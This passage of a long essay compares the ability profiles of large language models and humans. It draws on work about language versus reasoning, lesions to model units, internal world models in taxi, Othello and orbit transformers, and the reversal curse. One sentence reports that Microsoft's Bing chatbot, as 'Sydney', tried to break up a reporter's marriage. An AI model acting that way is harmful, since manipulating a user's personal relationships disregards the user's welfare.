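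An AI system that has one ability without another may be evidence of the same sort. It shows that the first can exist without the second, and perhaps that what we took for a single ability is really two. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that people regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, the sensible conclusion was that playing chess well does not require general intelligence. One could draw that conclusion without settling what kind of mind, if any, Deep Blue had.

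### Four questions for each case

The test is whether the model's scores and people's scores cross over by margins too wide to be noise. They do if people score 60 on X and 95 on Y while the model scores 90 on X and 30 on Y. A model doesn't pass merely by doing better on X than on Y.

An unsuitable test or differences in training could also explain uneven abilities. To rule out an unsuitable test, researchers have to give humans and models comparable conditions, which is easy to get wrong. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.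 Differences in training are harder to equalise, since LLMs have no childhood and train on trillions of words, more than any human has read.

If LLMs are a kind, we should be able to predict how the next one will behave, so a failure that disappears in a later model was probably specific to the old one. In early 2023 a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an alter ego called Sydney and tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Schneider notes that such outbursts became rarer as companies retrained their models with human feedback. However, developers can also train a model on the exact examples its predecessor got wrong, so researchers need new variants of the task to tell whether the weakness has gone. A persistent failure isn't conclusive either, since models from different companies learn from much the same text.

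The profile argument is about internal differences, and researchers can look inside artificial networks for them. Millière and Buckner recommend combining careful behavioural tests with experiments on the network's internal workings. A network may not use all the information its internal activity contains, so researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes too. Lasri and colleagues, for example, erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural from a language model's activity, and the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

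Neuropsychologists could never do this to HM, or put the missing part back afterwards. But an experiment on a model shows only how the model does a task. To show that people do it differently, researchers also have to know how people do it, and for many abilities they know less about that than about the model's method.

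## Fluent language with weaker reasoning

Almost everyone who can write a fluent paragraph can also add two three-digit numbers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote fluent paragraphs but did badly at sums like these. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) argued that such gaps make sense once we treat language and thought as separate abilities.

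"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" challenges two mistaken assumptions. The first is that anything good at language must be good at thinking. People naturally assume this because the fluent speakers they meet can think, and the Turing test relies on the same link. Even Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, led some users to credit it with intelligence. The second is that anything bad at thinking must be a bad model of language. Critics assume this when they dismiss LLMs as models of human language because LLMs lack common sense.

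### Formal and functional competence

Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language. People who have it for English accept "blick" as a possible word but reject "bnick". They say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", although the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. They also know that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is an acceptable exception.

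Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, and it depends on abilities that are not specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues discuss formal reasoning (such as logic and mathematics), knowledge of the world, social reasoning, and situation modelling, which means keeping track of people and objects as a story unfolds. They count the meanings of words and how they combine as part of formal competence, and general knowledge about the things words refer to as part of functional competence. Unlike Millière and Rathkopf, they do not use "competence" as the opposite of "performance".

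### Thought without language

The distinction between language and thinking comes from research on people. Global aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, destroys nearly all of a person's ability to produce and understand language. Yet some people with severe aphasia can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. They could not do these things if thinking drew on the same resources as language.

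Brain imaging in healthy adults supports the same conclusion. Researchers locate a person's language areas by using fMRI, which tracks brain activity, to compare responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. The areas that respond more to sentences are in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. They respond when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when people do sums, follow logical arguments, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Logic, mathematics and code engage a different set of regions, the multiple demand network, even when the problem is presented in words. Patients with more damage to that network do worse on tests of fluid intelligence, which measure how well people solve unfamiliar problems.

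In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) treat the language areas as a natural kind. Fedorenko and Ivanova also co-authored the paper on LLMs. Other neuroscientists disagree with parts of this picture. Elliot Murphy and Oscar Woolnough, for example, object that it relies too heavily on fMRI.

Semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, produces nearly the opposite pattern. People with it can still speak but lose their knowledge of the world. They may not know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when tested with pictures instead of words. Evidence from humans alone therefore shows a double dissociation between language and world knowledge.

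### Language without much thought

There was strong evidence that the models of the time had formal competence. BLiMP, a widely used test of grammar, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. One model scored 86 per cent, against 89 per cent for people, after training on roughly as much language as a child might encounter, so its success can't be explained by the trillions of words that commercial models train on.

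The evidence of weak functional competence was more piecemeal. GPT-3 did well at adding two-digit numbers but not at adding three-digit numbers or multiplying two-digit ones, and GPT-4 had similar trouble with larger numbers. LLMs also invented facts and produced sequences such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." One researcher tested LLMs on stories in which someone moves an object while another character is away, and claimed that they had mastered theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. When others added simple controls, such as having someone tell the absent character where the object was, the models scored below chance.

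Sometimes the gap shows up within a single construction. LLMs are sensitive to the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when given that sentence and told that the syntax is better, they can have trouble concluding that the semantics is better too.

Mahowald and colleagues also noticed that models acquire the two competences differently. Learning to predict the next word was enough for grammar, but good results on functional tasks often took extra training on those tasks or on human feedback, or a connection to an outside tool such as a calculator. They concluded that a model that uses language as people do would probably need separate mechanisms for the two competences, which engineers could build in or which might emerge during training.

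### A patient and a machine

A person with global aphasia can do a sum that GPT-3 gets wrong, and GPT-3 can write a sentence that the person can't. Like the patients HM and KF, each succeeds where the other fails. Nobody seems to have given both the same tests, but each would surely score far higher than the other on some of them, so we can't describe GPT-3 as a human-like mind with less of some general resource.

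The usual inference to separate components, though, assumes that the subjects being compared share an architecture, and a stroke patient and a transformer do not. We therefore cannot use the patient's abilities to infer how GPT-3 works inside, or GPT-3's abilities to infer how the patient's brain was organised before the stroke.

The patient still shows that an adult can think without much language, and GPT-3 shows that a system can learn grammar without learning to reason well. GPT-3's command of grammar surprised many linguists, who had argued that no purely statistical learner could master complex syntax.

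GPT-3's combination of fluent language and weaker reasoning also has a simpler explanation. LLMs already had good grammar at the size of GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. Their grammar then levelled off, while their reasoning kept improving with size and extra training. The gap could be a resource artefact, meaning that grammar is just the less demanding task. To rule that out, we would need a machine that reasons well in broken grammar, and nobody had a reason to build one.

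Mahowald and colleagues compare an LLM to one part of a human brain rather than concluding that it has an alien mind. They ask critics to "give language models a break" because the brain's language areas can't do mathematics either. On this view, GPT-3's abilities are uneven because it resembles those language areas working alone. They admit the comparison is loose, since LLMs also learn to predict things like line breaks. But it shows that a gap in scores is weak evidence by itself, since the gap is consistent with both a different kind of mind and a fragment of our own.

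### The objection from integration

In *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) reject the argument of the 2023 preprint. They say that dissociations in atypical people are "proof of integration of allegedly separate modules" in typical ones, since we only notice that two abilities can be separated because they normally work together. They add that even if language and thought use different mechanisms in adults, the two need not develop separately in children, and that language may shape thought in ways that tests of aphasic patients don't detect.

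The point about integration does little to weaken the case, because distinct components can work together. HM's short-term and long-term memory did so before his operation, and psychologists still had good reason to call them separate. The brain imaging also comes from typical adults, so the case doesn't rest on patients alone.

The point about development is better, and it fits what Davies noted about developmental disorders. Mahowald and colleagues accept much of it in the 2024 version of their paper. They do not claim that a model trained only on text could never acquire functional competence, because babies learn new categories more easily when they hear a label for them, and children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late. An LLM learns about grammar, arithmetic and other people's beliefs from the same stream of text, so its abilities could easily be more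 entangled than a child's, and we can't determine whether they are from evidence about adult brains.

Leivada and colleagues also doubt that LLMs have formal competence. They report that ChatGPT accepted a sentence with an agreement error and explained that the past-tense verb "was" agrees with the plural subject "sounds". It also misread a sentence about a child eating breakfast with dirty socks, as if the socks were the breakfast. Few people would make these mistakes. But Hu and Frank found that asking models to judge sentences underrates what they have learned about grammar. A few exchanges with one chatbot in 2023 are also weak evidence compared with scores on thousands of sentence pairs.

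### Switching off language units

Researchers can disable chosen parts of a model, much as a stroke damages parts of a patient's brain. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used neuroscientists' method for finding the brain's language areas. They gave 18 models 240 sentences of twelve words each and 240 strings of twelve non-words, recorded how strongly each unit responded, and selected the units whose responses to sentences most exceeded their responses to non-words. Like the brain's language areas, these units responded much less to equations and computer code.

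The team then set the chosen units to zero in ten of the models and, for comparison, did the same with units picked at random. Removing 0.125 per cent of the units, or about 164 of the 131,072 in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, reduced scores on three language benchmarks. The effect size was 0.8 standard deviations, against 0.1 for random units. With 1 per cent removed, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same share of units was removed at random.

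In similar searches, only three of ten models seemed to have specialised reasoning units, and only four had specialised social units. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report no human-like separation between language and other abilities. A model without its language units can't make sense of any sentence, so it fails every task given in words. This is partly because of the test format. Someone with global aphasia would also fail a logic test read aloud in English, which is why neuropsychologists use pictures, digits and chess pieces.

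Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) make a more serious criticism of the lesions themselves in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* A unit's activation is rarely zero, so setting it to zero can push the network into a state that it never enters in normal use. This violates the neuropsychological assumption of subtractivity, because the lesion adds something abnormal as well as removing something. Some units also have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation will tend to select these units, and disturbing them even slightly can wreck a model. The random controls do little to rule out this problem, because a small random sample will contain few such units. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have removed a handful of crucial outliers rather than a language system.

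The size of the lesion matters too. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, located the units most involved in grammar and removed various proportions of them. Removing the top 0.5 per cent reduced scores on BLiMP by 5.34 per cent on average, against 0.97 per cent for random units. Removing 5 per cent reduced scores by 15.17 per cent, against 12.72 per cent for random units, so at that size random removal did nearly as much harm.

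### Separate circuits for grammar and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues looked instead for circuits. A circuit is the smallest part of a network that can do a task by itself when everything outside it receives misleading input. To find the circuit for verb agreement, for example, they gave a model "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are". They then fed most of the network the activations it would have had for "The key on the cabinet". If the remaining part still favours "are", that part is doing the work. They measure this as

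faithfulness = (circuit's score − misled model's score) / (whole model's score − misled model's score)

and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. They did this for five formal tasks and five functional ones in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. One functional task was to continue "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

The circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the circuits for functional tasks. If models had a single system for grammar, the formal circuits should overlap a lot with each other and little with the rest. The team measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs. The English sentences in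 the functional tasks can't alone explain the small overlap between formal and functional circuits, since the circuit for bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" overlapped with the formal ones about as much.

The team got a different answer when it ran each circuit on the other tasks and recorded how much of the whole model's performance it recovered. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit came from one group and the task from the other. These are all low, so circuits generally did poorly on each other's tasks. Even so, when the team grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks ended up together. Hanna and colleagues prefer this measure because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most, but the separation it shows is faint.

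### Lesions in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much sharper division. Fedorenko is one of the authors here too. They used six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning (will this object float?) and 9 on social reasoning (how does Ali feel after winning?). Each problem came with a near-copy that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored every neuron:

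importance = (activation on the original − activation on the near-copy) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's answer shifts when the neuron's activation changes slightly. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two problems and affects the answer. The neurons selected for each task were the top 0.1 per cent, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

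On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons, and two from different domains shared 3.0 per cent. When the team grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains. Some of the overlap within domains is unsurprising, because three of the eight language tasks test whether words like "this" and "those" match their nouns, and nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic or simple equations. But tasks as different as mathematics and computer code also shared far more neurons with each other than with physical reasoning.

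They then disabled the neurons that mattered for one task and tested the model on the others. To keep the network in a normal state, they gave each disabled neuron the activation it would have had on the near-copy instead of setting it to zero.

| Neurons disabled | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
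| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The top row describes the kind of machine missing from the comparison with aphasia, one that makes mistakes in syntax and word forms but mostly still reasons correctly. These were models with disabled language neurons. Models with disabled physical-reasoning neurons drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Two damaged copies of one model had the same architecture before the damage, unlike a patient and GPT-3, so the universality assumption holds. The lesions are also at different sites, as Teuber required. This pattern doesn't prove strict modularity, as networks such as Plaut's show, but the researchers could also check directly how many neurons the tasks share.

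The two versions of a sum have the same grammar, so a neuron that handles grammar will have nearly the same activation on both, and swapping one value for the other hardly disables it. This makes the figure for language neurons look better than it should. Han and colleagues report similar results with averages or zeros instead, which answers most of this worry.

AlKhamissi and colleagues destroyed nearly all of their models' abilities by removing language units, while Han and colleagues destroyed few, because the two groups removed different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed units that respond more strongly to sentences than to gibberish, which probably include many that any verbal task needs. Han and colleagues removed neurons that determine whether a model writes "is" or "are", which matter much less to the rest of its work.

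Results like these are sensitive to how researchers measure importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search in 17 models for neurons specific to Chinese and neurons specific to English. Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Disabling the English neurons reliably hurt English more in only five, so only five showed a full double dissociation. When the researchers instead ranked neurons by activation size in nine of the models, the Chinese and English results each held in seven. Han and colleagues, however, varied both the proportion of neurons they removed and the way they removed them, and found the same pattern.

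Their comparison with the brain is rougher than their comparison between tasks. They sorted the tasks by which brain network each *should* engage, but many of those tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. A division into the same four areas is also weak evidence about how the work gets done inside each, since two systems can both separate language from arithmetic and still process them differently.

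### Models trained to reason

The 2023 contrast between models' language and reasoning scores is mostly out of date. The six models that Han and colleagues tested averaged 85 per cent on the language tasks and 81 per cent on physical reasoning, the lowest of the four domains. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability. The team counted a task only if a model got both versions of a problem right at least 60 per cent of the time, and they added worked examples to seven of the physical tasks because accuracy was too low without them. But developers have since trained models at length to reason, and those models solve mathematics far beyond three-digit addition, as a later section describes. Practice has closed most of the gap, as we should expect if the gap came from training.

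The claim about learning has held up better. Hanna and colleagues credit the recent gains in reasoning to intensive training after the word-prediction stage, but still find that models learn grammar much more easily than other abilities. People show a similar difference, though. Children learn the grammar of their first language without lessons, then spend years at school learning arithmetic and algebra.

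Newer models may reason in a less human way. They write out intermediate steps in words before they answer, whereas people with global aphasia reason with hardly any words. The lesion experiments don't settle whether this difference matters, because their accuracy figures come from short completions or choices between given answers. Han and colleagues inspected the damaged models' longer output but didn't score it. A better test would be to disable a reasoning model's language neurons partway through a long written proof. If the proof then failed, the model's reasoning would depend on its language in a way that the patients' reasoning does not.

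## Accurate prediction without a consistent map of the world

Functional competence, as Mahowald and colleagues describe it, includes keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds. AI researchers discuss this ability in terms of world models. A world model is an internal state that tracks the situation the data describe, such as the positions of the pieces in a chess game that a system knows only as a list of moves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that rats that have learned a maze can take shortcuts they have never walked.

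Researchers disagree about whether LLMs have world models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that systems which generate text piece by piece cannot have them. The question matters to the profile argument because we expect anyone who can direct a taxi between any two points in Manhattan to know how its streets connect. A system that could give such directions without knowing this would be unlike us.

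### Directions for a taxi

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride was a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north, northwest, east". The training data included no map. One model was trained on the shortest routes between pairs of points, another on the shortest routes after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

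All three models chose a legal next move nearly 100 per cent of the time. For pairs of points not seen in training, the shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. For each model, a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases.

They then worked out what Manhattan would have to look like for a model's directions to be correct. They collected 6,400 routes from the random-route model and drew a map, adding a false street only when a route was impossible without one. The map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that had to pass over others like flyovers. When the team inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the strange map.

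A model can choose legal moves without tracking its exact position, because different positions can allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example, a variant of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Legal moves are much harder to choose by chance in Manhattan, where an untrained transformer did so only 3 per cent of the time. But many intersections there share the same legal moves, so a model can get the next move right while confusing one intersection with another.

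### Two tests of consistency

Suppose an avenue runs north through ten junctions and stops at a river. A taxi at the third junction and a taxi at the eighth have the same legal next moves, but only the first taxi can go "north, north, north". The *distinction* test checks whether the model can tell apart two routes that end at different places. The model should accept "north, north, north" after a route to the third junction and reject it after a route to the eighth.

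The *compression* test takes two routes that reach the same place on trips with the same destination, such as "north, east" and "east, north" around a block. The taxi's possible next moves depend only on where it is, so the model should accept the same continuations after both routes. In both tests, a model accepts a continuation if it gives each move a probability above 1 per cent.

Vafa and colleagues scored distinction partly by its recall:

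recall = separating continuations that the model also separates / all separating continuations

A separating continuation is legal from the first place but not from the second, like "north, north, north" above. The compression test used 30 continuations sampled after one route, and the model failed if it rejected any of them after the other. This standard is strict, since a single mistake in a long continuation counts as a failure.

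The team also tested what happened when the taxi left its intended route. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with a random legal one and let the model continue.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Legal routes, no moves replaced | 1% replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
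| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers tested the models by pushing the taxi off course, leaving every street open. In MIT's news story *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa instead described the test as closing 1 per cent of the streets, and said accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67. The failure of the shortest-route models is more striking with the streets open, because anyone with a map could have found another way. The random-route model's accuracy, though, hardly fell until the researchers replaced most of its moves.

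The models differed in more than the type of route. The random-route model was about 17 times larger and trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route model. Still, the shortest-route model's training data had no examples of a taxi taking a wrong turn and recovering, which may well explain much of its trouble.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in LLMs, using puzzles about how three people sit in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, scoring only 0.21 on compression, the measure of this consistency. The team didn't test people, who may also fail to notice that two differently worded sets of clues are equivalent.

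### The board inside the network

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of the squares played, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorised games, the paper trained a second copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible. That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

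They then trained a probe to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activity. At the best layer it misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with at least 25 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Since a network may hold information that it doesn't use, Li and colleagues also altered the activity until the probe classified a white disc on one square as black. The network's predictions for the next move shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

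Their first, simpler probes had failed, misclassifying more than 20 per cent of squares. These probes were linear, which means they could only take a weighted sum of the network's activity. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by whether they are black or white. The network had represented the board in a simple form, but not in the terms people usually use to describe it.

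Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the Othello models that Li's team had trained. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction. A model of the same design trained on human championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, and replacing 1 per cent of its moves cut the share of its games that were legal from 100 to 66 per cent. Champions avoid bad moves, so their games cover only a small part of what the rules allow. The championship set was also far smaller, at about 140,000 games. A transformer can therefore acquire a consistent model of a small world from lists of moves alone, but whether it does depends heavily on its training data.

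### A good map and a lost taxi

The random-route taxi model is harder to interpret, since it had the best scores in the Manhattan experiment and still failed half of the compression tests. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model's internal activity and found a pattern for each intersection. On new rides, these patterns identified the taxi's location with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. To check that the model uses them, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's real location with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model then produced the move that leads from the false location to the destination, which it never did without the replacement.

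They also found a sort of compass, which encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the strange map arises because the model sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns that interfere with each other. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the model makes a move that would be legal there. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the rides that Vafa's team used to draw the map. This would also explain why random errors gave a better map, since the model's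 own errors were not random.

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, and the model's activity placed both routes at the correct intersection in every pair. Yet 94 of the pairs had failed the compression test. The failures came later, when the continuation took the taxi into unfamiliar situations. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

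In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, this model has a competence that its performance partly hides. But it still failed nearly a third of the compression tests after the repair, and only the random-route models have the good map. In the shortest-route model, the patterns reached 90 per cent accuracy for only 12.7 per cent of intersections, and a probe could identify where a street leads for only 23.5 per cent of streets. The 2024 probe's average accuracy, a less strict measure, had made this model look nearly as good as the others. The shortest-route model had a working compass, so it could head in the right direction despite its poor map of the streets.

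### Orbits without gravity

A model might have a consistent map of one domain and still be unable to use it for anything new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. All the orbits obeyed Newton's law of gravitation:

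F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between the planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had learned to predict orbits using this law, it should quickly learn to predict the force. The team trained it further on our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, but its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

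The researchers then trained the transformer to report the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not depend on distance. A comparison method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible. The transformer behaved as if it had a separate rule of thumb for each sample.

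In the 2025 study, the team also took networks that had learned to predict legal Othello moves and trained them to give yes-or-no answers that depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than one that had never seen an Othello game. Some networks trained to write out the board got it wrong, but their boards often allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks keep only as much of the board as they need to tell which moves are legal.

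Beckmann and colleagues found a similar tendency in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns. They see this as an advantage, because if the model confuses two such intersections, its next move will still be legal. The tendency makes sense for a system that learns only by predicting the next move, but it doesn't help with other questions.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit result partly to how the model received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring bins were close together. After training, the model had only a rough sense of space, and a circular orbit became a few fuzzy clusters. LLMs have had similar trouble with the letters in "strawberry".

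Liu and colleagues gave their models the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. When a model could see the previous 100 positions, its activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. When it could see only two, its activity encoded the gravitational force, with an R² of about 0.999. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century without knowing about gravity, and Newton later explained them by a force. The model that saw 100 positions also predicted better over long stretches. An AI that predicts orbits accurately without Newton's law may therefore have a different model of the world, such as Kepler's, rather than none.

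This result doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because they asked whether a model would apply a law to a new task, while Liu's team asked only whether a probe could find the law. Limiting the model to two positions also gives it a large hint, since two successive positions are enough to determine the next in Newton's physics.

### Maps inside language models

The taxi, Othello and orbit models were each trained only on their own domain. Researchers have looked for similar maps in general LLMs, and some have reported that a probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activity. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) weakens this evidence by showing that coordinates are also fairly easy to recover from vectors that reflect only which words appear together. These vectors gave an R² of 0.79, against about 0.9 for the language model Llama-2-7B. The probe was clearly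 more accurate on Llama, with a median error of 758 kilometres against 2,448, but much of the model's apparent geography could come from associations between words.

Experiments that alter a model's activity are more informative. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave LLMs problems about relations between things. Models with more than ten billion parameters could infer unstated relations, even between things with made-up names. They stored the relations mostly as links between pairs and combined the links when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system in advance. Disturbing the stored links could implant "false memories" that changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

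### People's mental maps

Psychologists have doubted for some time that people navigate with a single accurate map in their heads. If people did, storing pairs of links would look like an alien way of representing the world. The classical view is that we place landmarks in one consistent system of coordinates. A rival view is that we remember a graph, a network of places joined by paths. On an intermediate view, the graph is labeled with rough distances along the paths and rough angles at the junctions.

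*Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) tested these ideas with a maze that could not exist. Participants wore virtual reality headsets and walked through a hedge maze with two "wormholes", which moved them to another part of the maze and turned them round. No flat map can represent such a place consistently. Participants built the wormholes into what they remembered. Their shortcuts pointed in directions that fit the impossible layout, and they generally didn't notice anything wrong. People relying on a flat map should have noticed a contradiction, or at least corrected for it, so Warren and colleagues took this as support for the labelled graph.

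*Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments* (Glennerster, 2020) reports a similar result from people who pointed towards targets in an environment with wormholes. A model in which separate regions could rotate independently explained their errors better than a single distorted map did.

People may form mental maps more readily in ordinary environments than in impossible ones. *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* (Peer, Brunec and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence for both kinds of knowledge and suggests that the same person may have both and use one or the other depending on the surroundings and the task.

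A labelled graph would fail a version of the compression test. If someone adds up the rough distances and angles along two routes to the same café, she can get two different positions for it, but she can still walk there. People and AI models can therefore both find their way without a consistent overall map, so this ability alone isn't evidence of a different kind of mind.

People's errors differ from those of the shortest-route taxi model. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) let people explore a new environment freely and then asked them to find targets, sometimes with detours. People most often chose routes they had never taken while exploring, and these were typically the shortest available. So people seem to know which paths connect, but to be vague or inconsistent about the geometry. The taxi model captured direction fairly well but street connections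 poorly, and a wrong turn could ruin its route.

The random-route model mostly lacks this seemingly unhuman profile, which the argument depends on. It learned the connections well and coped with detours, and like Chrastil and Warren's participants, it had learned from wandering. A fairer human comparison for the shortest-route model would be someone who has only ever followed the fastest route on a satnav. She might also struggle after a wrong turn, but she could see that there was no street to her left, whereas the model had only a list of moves to go on.

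The amount of experience that people and the model need is a stronger sign of a difference between them. People found new routes after exploring an environment on foot, while the shortest-route model had trained on 2.9 million rides and still couldn't handle detours. But the people explored a laboratory maze, which is much smaller than the model's Manhattan, and nobody has yet compared how a person and a transformer learn the same small town.

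## The reversal curse

The shortest-route taxi model did badly on any trip that departed from its training sequences. LLMs have a similar weakness with single facts. Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" often can't recall A when given B. This is a tempting case for the profile argument, because recalling a fact forwards and backwards seems like a single ability.

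### Invented celebrities and real parents

The main experiment needed facts that could not have been in any model's training data, so the researchers used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on a small set of new texts about these celebrities. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

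The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then answered newly worded questions about the first two groups.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is low partly because a description is harder than a name to reproduce word for word. Where the model scored zero, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried other training settings, a larger data set and models from another company, but reversal never worked. Reversal also failed equally in GPT-3 models from 350 million parameters upwards. If reversing a fact were just a harder version of recalling it, the largest model should have done at least a little better than the smallest.

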